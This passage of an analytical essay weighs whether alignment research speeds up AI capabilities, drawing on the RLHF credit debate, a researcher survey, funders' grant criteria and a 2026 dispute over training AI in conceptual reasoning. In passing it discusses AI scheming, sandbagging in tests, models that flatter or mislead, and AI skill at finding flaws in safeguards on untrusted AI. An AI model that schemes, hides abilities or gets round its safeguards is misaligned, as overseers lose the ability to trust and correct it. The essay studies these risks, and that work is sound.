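It may not even be possible to divide the credit. Christiano objected that if people credited every important event as generously as Habryka credited ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment. A commenter replied that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. If two founders start a company that neither would have started alone, the whole company depends on each of them. If ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF and also without free access, removing either would have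 cancelled the full $10 billion. Someone deciding whether to do a piece of research needs to know its counterfactual effect, not its fair share of the credit.

Habryka recalled arguing for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck, which would be better evidence than an explanation made afterwards. He remembered Christiano doubting that the effect would be so large, because capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF if it were that valuable. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering. If his account is right, the episode counts against relying on companies to notice which safety methods are profitable.

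RLHF is also famous because its effect was unusually large, so it is a poor guide to the typical project. Suppose that 99 alignment projects each bring AGI one hour closer and the hundredth brings it six weeks closer. The median speedup is one hour, but the mean is about eleven hours, nearly all of it from one project. Christiano's argument that safety researchers are a small share of the field is reasonable for the 99. For the hundredth, researchers would have to look at the details, especially whether their method fixes a problem that keeps customers from using AI.

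## What researchers say in surveys and what funders put in their rules

Researchers can seldom tell beforehand whether a project will be one of the 99 or the hundredth, so they have to decide how much of that risk to accept. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked about 125 alignment researchers for their views on behalf of AE Studio. Respondents rated two statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

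- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed with the first statement and about 65% with the second. In it, AE Studio used these results to introduce its argument for safety methods that add capability.

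More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so at least 30% must have both supported this and rejected the first statement. Those views are compatible if alignment research contributes very little to the pace of development, as Christiano argued.

Respondents also rated what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed. They expected it to regard capabilities and alignment as incompatible, though most respondents thought the two were compatible. If they were wrong about their colleagues, some researchers may be keeping quiet about useful projects because they wrongly expect disapproval. But the survey shows only the direction of the error, not its size, because each person gave a single rating for the whole community and did not estimate how many people would agree.

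### Who answered

According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company recruited respondents by posting the survey on LessWrong and offering to donate $40 to a charity for each researcher who had a current grant. About 80% of the sample, or roughly 100 people, had some kind of funding, so AE Studio's later phrase "over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers" is slightly generous. The donations it lists cover 93 people, but that count may be low because AE Studio stopped donating for new responses after 9 March, as it announced in *Survey for alignment researchers*.

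Most respondents were under 30, about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% led or helped lead an alignment organization. They included at least one person each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

One commenter had given up on the survey halfway because it was long and covered too many other topics, including personality. The commenter suspected that busy, senior people had done the same, and that some had distrusted a little-known company. AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes and that three quarters of the sample had worked on alignment for more than a year. This shows that the respondents were alignment researchers, but they may still not have been typical of the field.

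Dropout could also explain the mistaken predictions. If the researchers most opposed to capabilities work were the least willing to answer, the predictions may have been right about the community but wrong about an unrepresentative sample. But the same respondents accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues would find promising, and they would probably have done worse if the sample had been very unusual.

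### Statements that almost anyone can reject

A reader of AE Studio's post objected that both statements were too extreme to reveal much. In the first, "some probability" could mean one in a million, and the advance could be arbitrarily small. The second calls the two goals mutually exclusive, which would mean that nobody can make progress on both. Someone could be extremely wary of side effects and still disagree with both statements.

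Suppose a project would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. One researcher would do it only if it brought AGI less than a day closer, another would accept a month, and a third a year. All three should reject the first statement, although they would disagree about most of the projects in dispute. Even Hendrycks and Woodside, whose rule against side effects is not absolute, could reject it as easily as Christiano could.

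It is more surprising that about 30% did *not* disagree. Taken literally, the first statement would forbid nearly all alignment research, since hardly any of it has no chance at all of helping capabilities. Some of these people chose the neutral option, and others probably read "some probability" as "a serious probability". (Two respondents told AE Studio that the questions were unclear.)

Berg and colleagues think respondents disagreed because capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research can hardly speed it up. That may be right, but the survey had no question about reasons. A respondent might equally believe that alignment research speeds up AI a good deal but is still worth doing, or that nobody can separate alignment research from capabilities research. These beliefs lead to different decisions about a method like RLHF.

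It would be more useful to ask people how much sooner they would let AGI arrive in exchange for a one-point reduction in risk. Someone who answers "six months" values a year of delay at two points. Researchers could compare that answer directly with Christiano's or Soares's position, and funders could use it to judge a proposal.

More recent polls covered other topics. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* reports the views of 14 invited researchers and a larger number of forum readers in 2026. CaML wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, and the main results concern animals, compassion and extreme suffering. One result is indirectly relevant because it concerns interpretability, which Hendrycks considers one of the cleanest areas of safety research. Among the forum readers, 84% thought that deceptive AI would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability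 tools, while the invited researchers were more evenly divided. Researchers who share the readers' doubts would give up more by confining themselves to clean areas. However, about half of the invited researchers specialized in animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering, so they are a poor guide to the field.

### A rule about where the safety comes from

Funders have to make the same judgement about other people's projects, and some have written down their criteria. The most explicit rule is in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million call for proposals by the US National Science Foundation in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The rule excludes proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy.

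A method can satisfy the rule while also making a system more capable, because the rule concerns how the method makes the system safer. The reviewer model in the earlier example would probably pass even though it helped the agent finish more tasks, because its safety gain came from a separate authorization score. NSF says that safety may sometimes require improving performance by directly changing a system's internal logic. The rule therefore guards well against safetywashing but only weakly against capabilities externalities.

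Applicants also had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan a rigorous test. These requirements make it harder to relabel a product improvement as safety research. But the call excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, so training image classifiers to resist altered pictures could fail NSF's test even though it would pass Hendrycks's.

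The first awards, which NSF put at $10.9 million, went to 11 projects. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for learning safely, and only a few dealt directly with generative AI. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for instance, planned to create rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then improve the software. The project satisfies the rule because the safety gain doesn't come from better average driving, but it could still help a company sell driverless cars sooner. That seems a minor concern here, because selling more cars would probably do little to bring AGI closer. But a similar fix for a general-purpose AI agent would also satisfy the rule.

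### Competitive safety at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the NSF programme but didn't adopt the same general rule in its own calls. A draft of its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) starts from the alignment tax, arguing that companies and armed forces will have reasons to deploy powerful systems with possibly bad objectives if those are much cheaper or faster to build. The draft therefore seeks research that makes it "comparatively easier" to build powerful systems whose objectives people can be very confident about.

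The word "comparatively" excludes techniques that help safe and dangerous AI equally. But the draft has no test for side effects. It invites methods that improve human feedback, especially ones that train models to do tasks that would otherwise be difficult for them, and methods that make models truthful while keeping their scores on standard benchmarks high. Both could easily add capability. Applicants had to explain how success would reduce the risk of AI taking power from people, and Open Philanthropy promised to examine their explanations critically.

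Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives criteria for each of 21 research areas. It has no general rule against advancing capabilities, but several of the criteria bear on the question:

- **Failures that greater capability won't fix.** For research on jailbreaks and accidental misbehaviour, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. It excluded cases where the model merely makes a mistake, because it expects developers to fix those as they make models more capable.
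- **Work that companies won't do anyway.** Projects that move a model's reasoning into readable text had to go further than commercial researchers already have reason to go.
- **The cost of safer designs.** Open Philanthropy preferred proposals for more transparent kinds of model to include an estimate of how much harder it would be to reach leading performance with them. For entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, it preferred those with some chance of matching current methods in computing efficiency, though it would also consider more expensive ones.

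The first two criteria are versions of the counterfactual test. They direct money towards problems that ordinary progress will leave unsolved, which also makes funded projects less likely to produce mainly capability gains. The third is about the size of the alignment tax, which is also part of why Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to adversarial training. That method trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, and it can reduce a language model's general ability.

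In one area, Open Philanthropy explicitly welcomed capability gains. It wanted researchers to use knowledge of a model's internals to get the highest possible performance from it, perhaps by removing "noise" from its parameters. This was meant to stop a model from hiding dangerous abilities during tests. But a company could use the same technique to improve a product, so a general rule on side effects would have affected this project.

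### Case-by-case judgement at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks, has relied more on its managers' judgement. In 2023, one of them described this approach to a potential donor who was ready to give $300,000–400,000 but worried that AI safety was really a front for advancing capabilities.

The manager would not promise that a donation would do more good than harm. The manager thought that no action aimed at the distant future has much more than a 60–70% chance of being good on balance, and that the fund could most obviously do harm by advancing capabilities more than safety. The fund's managers look for this risk in applications and balance it against a project's benefits, but they differ about how much weight to give it. They are also more hopeful than many LessWrong readers about aligning current kinds of AI, and research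 on this tends to have larger side effects.

A large number of slightly good grants adds up to a reliable benefit only if their outcomes are not too correlated. Suppose each of 100 grants has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the outcomes are independent, the total is positive about 97% of the time. If all the grants depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 60%. The manager thought the real correlation was high. A fund's estimate of the value of a year of delay is one such shared assumption, because an error in it would affect how the fund judges every project with side effects.

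The fund's influence also depends on what applicants would do without a grant, which a rule based only on the proposed project leaves out. A second manager knew of people interviewing for capabilities jobs at Anthropic because they wanted something close to safety work and could find little else. If a grant pays for research that brings AGI one hour closer, and the researcher would otherwise have taken a job that brought it five hours closer, the grant delays AGI by four hours. The company might hire someone else, though, which would shorten the delay.

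This kind of judgement is flexible but hard for outsiders to check. The first manager admitted that the fund had not tracked past harm well enough to name its ten worst grants. Without a better record of past harm, neither donors nor managers can tell whether the managers have been giving side effects too little weight.

### Three proposals, four sets of criteria

Three invented proposals show how much the choice of criteria matters.

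- **Cheaper preference training.** The method gives the same results as RLHF with a tenth as many human comparisons. It works equally well for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- **Better refusals.** The method reduces the share of harmful requests that a model carries out from 4% to 1%, including requests written to get around its refusals. Scores on ordinary tasks don't change.
- **More accurate reasoning.** The method raises the share of questions a model answers correctly from 60% to 70%. The applicant calls it honesty research because the model makes fewer false statements.

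The table gives the most likely verdicts under each funder's criteria. The funders' reviewers might well disagree with some of them.

| Funder | Cheaper preference training | Better refusals | More accurate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | Probably no, since it makes training cheaper but not safer | Only the part that doesn't involve adversaries | No, since the safety gain comes from accuracy |
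| Open Philanthropy, 2021 draft | Probably yes, as better human feedback | Yes if it also works in unfamiliar situations | Possibly, as truthfulness |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Low priority, since companies want it anyway | Probably yes, if it prevents competent misbehaviour | Probably no, since greater capability fixes mistakes |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023 | Depends on the weight given to side effects | Depends mainly on how useful it is | Probably no |

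#### Cheaper preference training

Suppose a company spends $6 million on human comparisons for helpfulness and $4 million on comparisons for harmlessness. The new method reduces these costs to $0.6 million and $0.4 million. Adding harmlessness now costs $3.6 million less, so the development part of the alignment tax has fallen by 90%. But the company also saves $5.4 million on helpfulness, and so does a rival that trains only for helpfulness.

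By the 2021 draft's standard, the safe model has become comparatively easier to build, since the extra cost of safety has fallen from $4 million to $0.4 million. A critic of RLHF would point to the $5.4 million. The method has both effects, so a funder can't settle the matter by labeling it alignment or capabilities. The funder has to estimate how many developers would add harmlessness training because of the lower price, and what the others would do with the money they save. If nearly all developers already do such training, very few more may adopt it because of the lower price.

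#### Better refusals

This proposal has the smallest side effects on capability, but some funders' rules would still limit it. NSF excludes work on adversaries, which would rule out the part about requests written to get around refusals. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy placed separate monitoring systems in a different research area, so the method would have to change the model itself. Open Philanthropy also cared more about unintended misbehaviour than about harmful requests from users.

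As with the household robots, better refusals could also lead a company to release a powerful model that it had held back for fear of misuse. Funders applying the criteria in the table would probably miss this effect, except perhaps the Long-Term Future Fund, which weighs risks more broadly.

#### More accurate reasoning

The disagreement here comes from what "honesty" means. Like Hendrycks and Woodside, the 2021 draft distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, which it defines as not saying false things. A more accurate model says fewer false things, so the proposal could qualify as truthfulness research without making the model any more honest.

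Suppose that of a model's 100 answers, 60 are correct, 30 are sincere mistakes and 10 contradict something the model internally represents as true. The proposed method corrects 10 of the sincere mistakes, whereas a real honesty method would correct the 10 answers that the model "knows" to be false. Both raise accuracy to 70%, so a funder can't tell from the benchmark score which kind of method the applicant has. The funder would need separate results for questions where researchers have good evidence of what the model believes.

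NSF's rule works well for this proposal because it makes reviewers ask where the reduction in false statements came from. Reviewers using the 2025 criteria would probably reach the same verdict for a different reason. Developers are already working hard on accuracy, so a grant would add little safety beyond what they would soon have provided anyway.

#### When a fixed rule gives the wrong answer

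A funder that weighs benefits against side effects can approve projects that a strict rule would reject, but its decisions then depend on contested estimates. Suppose cheaper preference training would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points through wider adoption, but would also bring AGI one week closer. Better refusals would reduce the chance by 0.02 points and would not change when AGI arrives.

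| Value of a year of delay | Net reduction in risk from cheaper preference training | Net reduction in risk from better refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |
| 5 points | −0.02 points | 0.02 points |

Cheaper preference training is the better grant if a year is worth two points, but it does harm if a year is worth five. A funder that forbids all side effects would reject it even in the first case. The AE Studio survey doesn't show which value alignment researchers would choose, because people who hold either view could disagree with both of its statements.

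## The 2026 dispute over making AI better at alignment research

In 2026, safety researchers argued about training AI to do alignment research, a more ambitious way to lower the alignment tax. Much of what Leike called the development tax is the cost of researchers' time. If AI did more of their work, developers could align each new model more cheaply, and perhaps sooner. The danger is that an AI that is good at alignment research may also be good at building more powerful AI.

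Supporters hope to avoid this by choosing skills that alignment research needs more than capabilities research does. Their main candidate is conceptual reasoning, which *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) defines as reasoning about questions where evidence is limited, nobody can practically verify the answer, and people have to rely heavily on argument. Examples include much of philosophy and the question of whether an alignment method will still work on AI far smarter than people. Models tend to be worse at such questions because their training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback.

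### What supporters hope to gain

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny gave the most detailed plan in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They expect that people will eventually have to let AI do nearly all safety research and make many strategic decisions. If time is short, they want this handover to happen when AI is only just good enough, because weaker AI is easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming (hiding bad aims until it can act on them). But if models lag in philosophy and judgement, people will have to wait for stronger and more dangerous ones. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI to become able to do all the safety work earlier relative to when it gains more dangerous abilities. They accept that some general acceleration "might be unavoidable".

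Greenblatt and Stastny also describe an alignment tax that would apply after the handover: the effort needed to keep each new generation of AI trustworthy and wise, relative to the effort needed to make it more capable. This tax could be negligible, or safety could take ten times as much effort as capabilities. They expect it to fall over time, because they think that safety work depends more on thinking and less on computing power than capabilities work does, and that AI will make thinking abundant.

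To improve the neglected skills, they suggest training on tasks that require judgement but can be scored, such as forecasting, and collecting human feedback on conceptual work. They are much less keen on making AI more useful in general, which would clearly speed up AI progress.

Wei Dai had made a different case earlier that month in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, arguing that an AI with good strategic judgement might realize that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and help persuade people to pause. A pause would give people more time to align AI but wouldn't in itself lower the alignment tax. Dai meant the idea for people who are fairly confident that near-human-level AI will be aligned, and warned that it could backfire if the AI isn't. A commenter on the essay added that strategic skill would make even a moderately misaligned AI more dangerous.

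A third group came to the subject from decision theory. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen raised about $80,000 through the funding site Manifund for a project based at Redwood. They wanted to improve how AI handles acausal interactions, in which agents that can't affect one another still take each other's likely choices into account. Thomas Larsen, a donor, worried that they might make no progress, and that any progress might not be good on balance. Nguyen later reported that the team had turned to conceptual reasoning because it wanted useful AI research assistants as early as possible. Nguyen called conceptual research "differentially useful" for safety compared with capabilities research, but gave no measurements to support this.

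### Fewer plausible mistakes

Some safety researchers had already argued for working on capabilities. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* (2022) includes the argument that people need to understand how AGI works before they can align it, so earlier capabilities research would give them more time to study it.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) makes a narrower case. "Slop" here means AI output that looks right at first glance but is wrong. When its writer asked models for new mathematical proofs, they produced ones that assumed what they were meant to prove, and the mistakes took longer to find as models improved. The argument, which builds on one by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, goes roughly like this:

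1. Companies will use early powerful AI for both capabilities and alignment research.
2. They can quickly test whether an idea makes AI more capable now, and discard it if it doesn't. They can't safely test whether an alignment method works on superintelligence.
3. Convincing but wrong alignment ideas will therefore survive, and a company may build superintelligence in the belief that it has solved alignment.
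4. AI that preferred valid reasoning to persuasive answers, and knew the limits of its own knowledge, would make this less likely.
5. Capabilities researchers want such AI too, so on this topic the interests of the two fields coincide.

A commenter objected that shared interests are no reason to go faster, because if a project brings both helpful and dangerous abilities forward by six months, safety researchers could get the same result by pausing their work for six months. In the invented example below, AI becomes good at alignment research in month 24 and dangerous in month 30.

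| Project | AI good at alignment research | Dangerous AI | Months in which AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 24 | month 30 | 6 |
| Improves both kinds of ability equally | month 20 | month 26 | 6 |
| Improves mostly alignment research | month 20 | month 29 | 9 |

The project that improves both equally gains nothing, and everyone loses four months. The project that improves mostly alignment research gives AI three more months to help, but people working on laws or treaties still lose a month.

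Step 2 gives some reason to expect that reducing slop would help alignment more than capabilities. Companies can already discard bad capabilities ideas, so they have less need for an AI to warn them about those. But an AI's warnings only help if companies listen. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* agrees that sharing almost any insight about capabilities with companies is a bad idea if they don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed.

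### The case that both fields need the same skills

Later in 2026, a critic on LessWrong argued that the whole family of proposals was a bad bet. Current AI is bad at messy conceptual problems and unreliable where nobody can check the answer. The critic thinks these weaknesses hold back capabilities research as well as alignment research, because inventing a new model design or choosing a promising line of research also takes judgement that no quick test can replace.

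A narrower target might not help, because training on one subject can affect performance on others. The critic pointed out that training models on logic puzzles had improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. The critic also cited step-by-step prompting, a trick known early in the AI Dungeon community, which had looked harmless but worked on many kinds of problems. Even if a technique improved only philosophy, a company could try it on AI research.

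Faster progress would also leave less time for plans that AI can't speed up much. Soares's argument about serial research is one version of this worry, but the critic was mostly concerned with politics. People campaigning for a pause or trying to get a bill through Congress would gain little from AI that was six months more advanced, while AI companies would gain a great deal and would also have the best models for lobbying.

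Richard Ngo raises a similar concern about an organization called Resolution in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He worries that its plan to automate alignment research will produce a lot of capabilities progress.

### Skills that companies neglect

The longest reply to the critic came from a researcher who had worked on a decision theory dataset, probably Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote most of the questions in Redwood's decision theory benchmark, according to Epoch AI. The researcher argued mainly that outsiders should work on skills that AI companies neglect. Companies spend enormous sums on coding, AI research and other general skills, so a few outsiders can do little good or harm there. Companies have much less reason to train models in philosophy, so outsiders can make a real difference. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* gives the same reason for the team's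 choice of projects, and adds that ordinary training may make some of these skills worse, for instance by teaching models to flatter.

The critic thought this argument was inconsistent. Supporters seemed to believe that making AI better at alignment research is easy, that the skills overlap with capabilities, and that capabilities researchers have already made all the easy advances. But if the skills overlap, an easy advance in one area should also be an easy advance in the other.

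But all three beliefs can be true. Suppose judging a philosophical argument takes both general reasoning and practice in philosophy, and a model does only as well as its weaker skill allows. If it scores 80 on general reasoning and 30 on practice in philosophy, raising the 30 to 60 doubles its performance on philosophy. Its AI research doesn't improve, because that draws on the same general reasoning but not on practice in philosophy.

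The reply illustrates this with Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan with very few speakers. A speaker could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu, even without being able to improve their debating in English, which needs mostly the same skills. Similarly, the researcher had seen older Claude models reason absurdly about decision theory, for instance preferring an action "because 0>1", but did not remember them making such mathematical mistakes elsewhere. A little training might be enough to get a model to use skills it already has.

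The comparison answers the charge of inconsistency, but philosophy may be harder to separate from AI research than a language is. Knowing Ainu grammar doesn't help anyone design a neural network, whereas skill at judging arguments that nobody can check might well help a researcher decide which experiment to run.

The Redwood researcher had two answers to this worry. First, the researcher thinks creativity has no special connection with philosophy. When a computer can check the answers, a developer can generate an enormous number of attempts and reward the rare one that contains a clever new idea. Nobody can reliably pick out that attempt in philosophy, so checkable problems would be better for training more creative AI researchers. Second, capabilities researchers often say a proposed philosophy dataset is too far from what people use models for to help much. This evidence is second-hand,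 but it comes from people who would like to find useful data.

The critic's example of step-by-step prompting is harder to dismiss. The Redwood researcher agreed that training techniques tend to work in many areas, and therefore preferred to make datasets and tests, such as recordings of philosophers' discussions. That seems safer than inventing new techniques. However, Nguyen's update had described improving conceptual reasoning through elicitation, which means getting more out of abilities a model already has, and step-by-step prompting was an elicitation technique.

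#### How neglected the skills are

The scores that Cooper and colleagues published in August 2026 give some idea of how much companies neglect conceptual reasoning. Their index combines three benchmarks:

- **LMCA (60% of the index)** has 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts that each defend a position. Experts rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings are close to theirs.
- **ACCoRD (20%)** tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent. It should not, for example, think that A and B together are more likely than A alone.
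- **DTBench (20%)** has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies of oneself or accurate predictions of one's own behaviour.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible score on the whole index is about 91, because even experts disagree about arguments. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to reach its ceiling in about a year.

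Companies may be neglecting these skills, but their models are still improving quickly, so outsiders may only bring forward gains that would have come anyway. But the models from Anthropic, Meta and Google that did best on many other benchmarks were not their companies' best on this one, which suggests that conceptual reasoning is at least partly separate from general capability.

Neglectedness can also make a side effect worse. The Redwood researcher's more serious worry was about skills that would help AI take over but that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around untrusted AI. Outsiders can't do much to speed up progress in AI's coding ability, but they could greatly speed up progress in a skill that nobody else is working on.

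### Whether people could trust the AI

The critic also doubted that a lack of conceptual skill is what prevents a handover. People need to know that an AI is good at alignment research and is honestly trying to do it well. The critic expected the skill to come with more capable models anyway, while current models still flatter and mislead people.

In the example above, suppose nobody can trust AI with alignment research until month 28. Without a project, the AI can help for two months before dangerous AI arrives in month 30. The project that mostly improves alignment research makes the AI skilled by month 20, but people still can't trust it until month 28. Because the project also brings dangerous AI forward to month 29, the AI can help for only one month.

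The Redwood researcher replied that current models are aligned well enough for greater skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was. This is a good answer for work that people can check, but a weaker one for the plan to hand over nearly all safety research, much of which nobody could check. Greenblatt and Stastny assume that someone has dealt with scheming separately. They think scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk if a careful developer had months to spare.

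The benefit also depends on what the company does with the improved AI. A LessWrong writer who broadly agreed with Greenblatt and Stastny pointed out that better conceptual reasoning reduces the danger from scheming if the company settles for a smaller model. If the company keeps training until a fixed date, it gets an equally powerful model that may be better at reasoning about its own aims and at undermining tests. If it never hands the work over to the AI, people checking the AI's output will remain the bottleneck.

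The critic would rather work on alignment directly, for instance by stopping models from noticing when someone is testing them. A commenter replied that AIs that are better at research would speed up this work too. The critic wasn't sure that the proposals would do harm on balance, but thought other projects were equally promising and less risky.

### An experiment on transfer

The main factual disagreement is about how much better a model gets at AI research when someone trains it in conceptual reasoning. Greenblatt and Stastny already suggest testing which kinds of training improve the skills they want. Researchers could run a similar test to look for side effects:

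1. Make two copies of a strong model. Train one on conceptual reasoning, and give the other, the control, the same amount of additional ordinary training.
2. Test both on new conceptual problems, using ratings from experts who did not help with the training data. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, so a model trained on them might learn one person's taste.
3. Test both on alignment research. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest asking AI to reproduce unpublished conceptual work from organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
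4. Test both on AI research with quick feedback, such as making a training run cheaper, and on choosing which of several proposed experiments to run, where the researchers already know the results but the models don't.
5. Test whether the trained model has become better at finding flaws in safeguards.
6. Repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, because training may carry over more widely in larger ones.

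The invented results below show how many points the trained model might gain over the control.

| Test | If the skills are mostly separate | If they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| New conceptual problems | 10 | 10 |
| Alignment research | 6 | 6 |
| AI research with quick feedback | 0 | 1 |
| Choosing AI experiments | 1 | 6 |

Researchers could convert these gains into months of ordinary progress. Suppose new models usually gain one point a month on the alignment test and two points a month on choosing experiments. If the skills are mostly separate, the training puts models six months ahead on alignment research and two weeks ahead on choosing experiments. If the skills overlap, it puts them three months ahead on choosing experiments. Even then, dangerous AI would probably arrive less than three months sooner, because choosing experiments is only one part of AI research and companies might soon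 have made the same gain themselves.

The critic promised to reconsider if someone showed that a narrow skill could improve without a more general mechanism behind it, so a result like the one in the first column should matter a lot to the critic. The Redwood researcher would probably be harder to persuade, because they wrote that the decision to do this work doesn't depend much on how far training generalizes.

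To test the critic's worry about techniques, the researchers would also have to apply the same training method to AI research problems. If it worked equally well on those problems, publishing the method could speed up capabilities even if publishing the philosophy dataset would not. They could still share the dataset and keep the method private.
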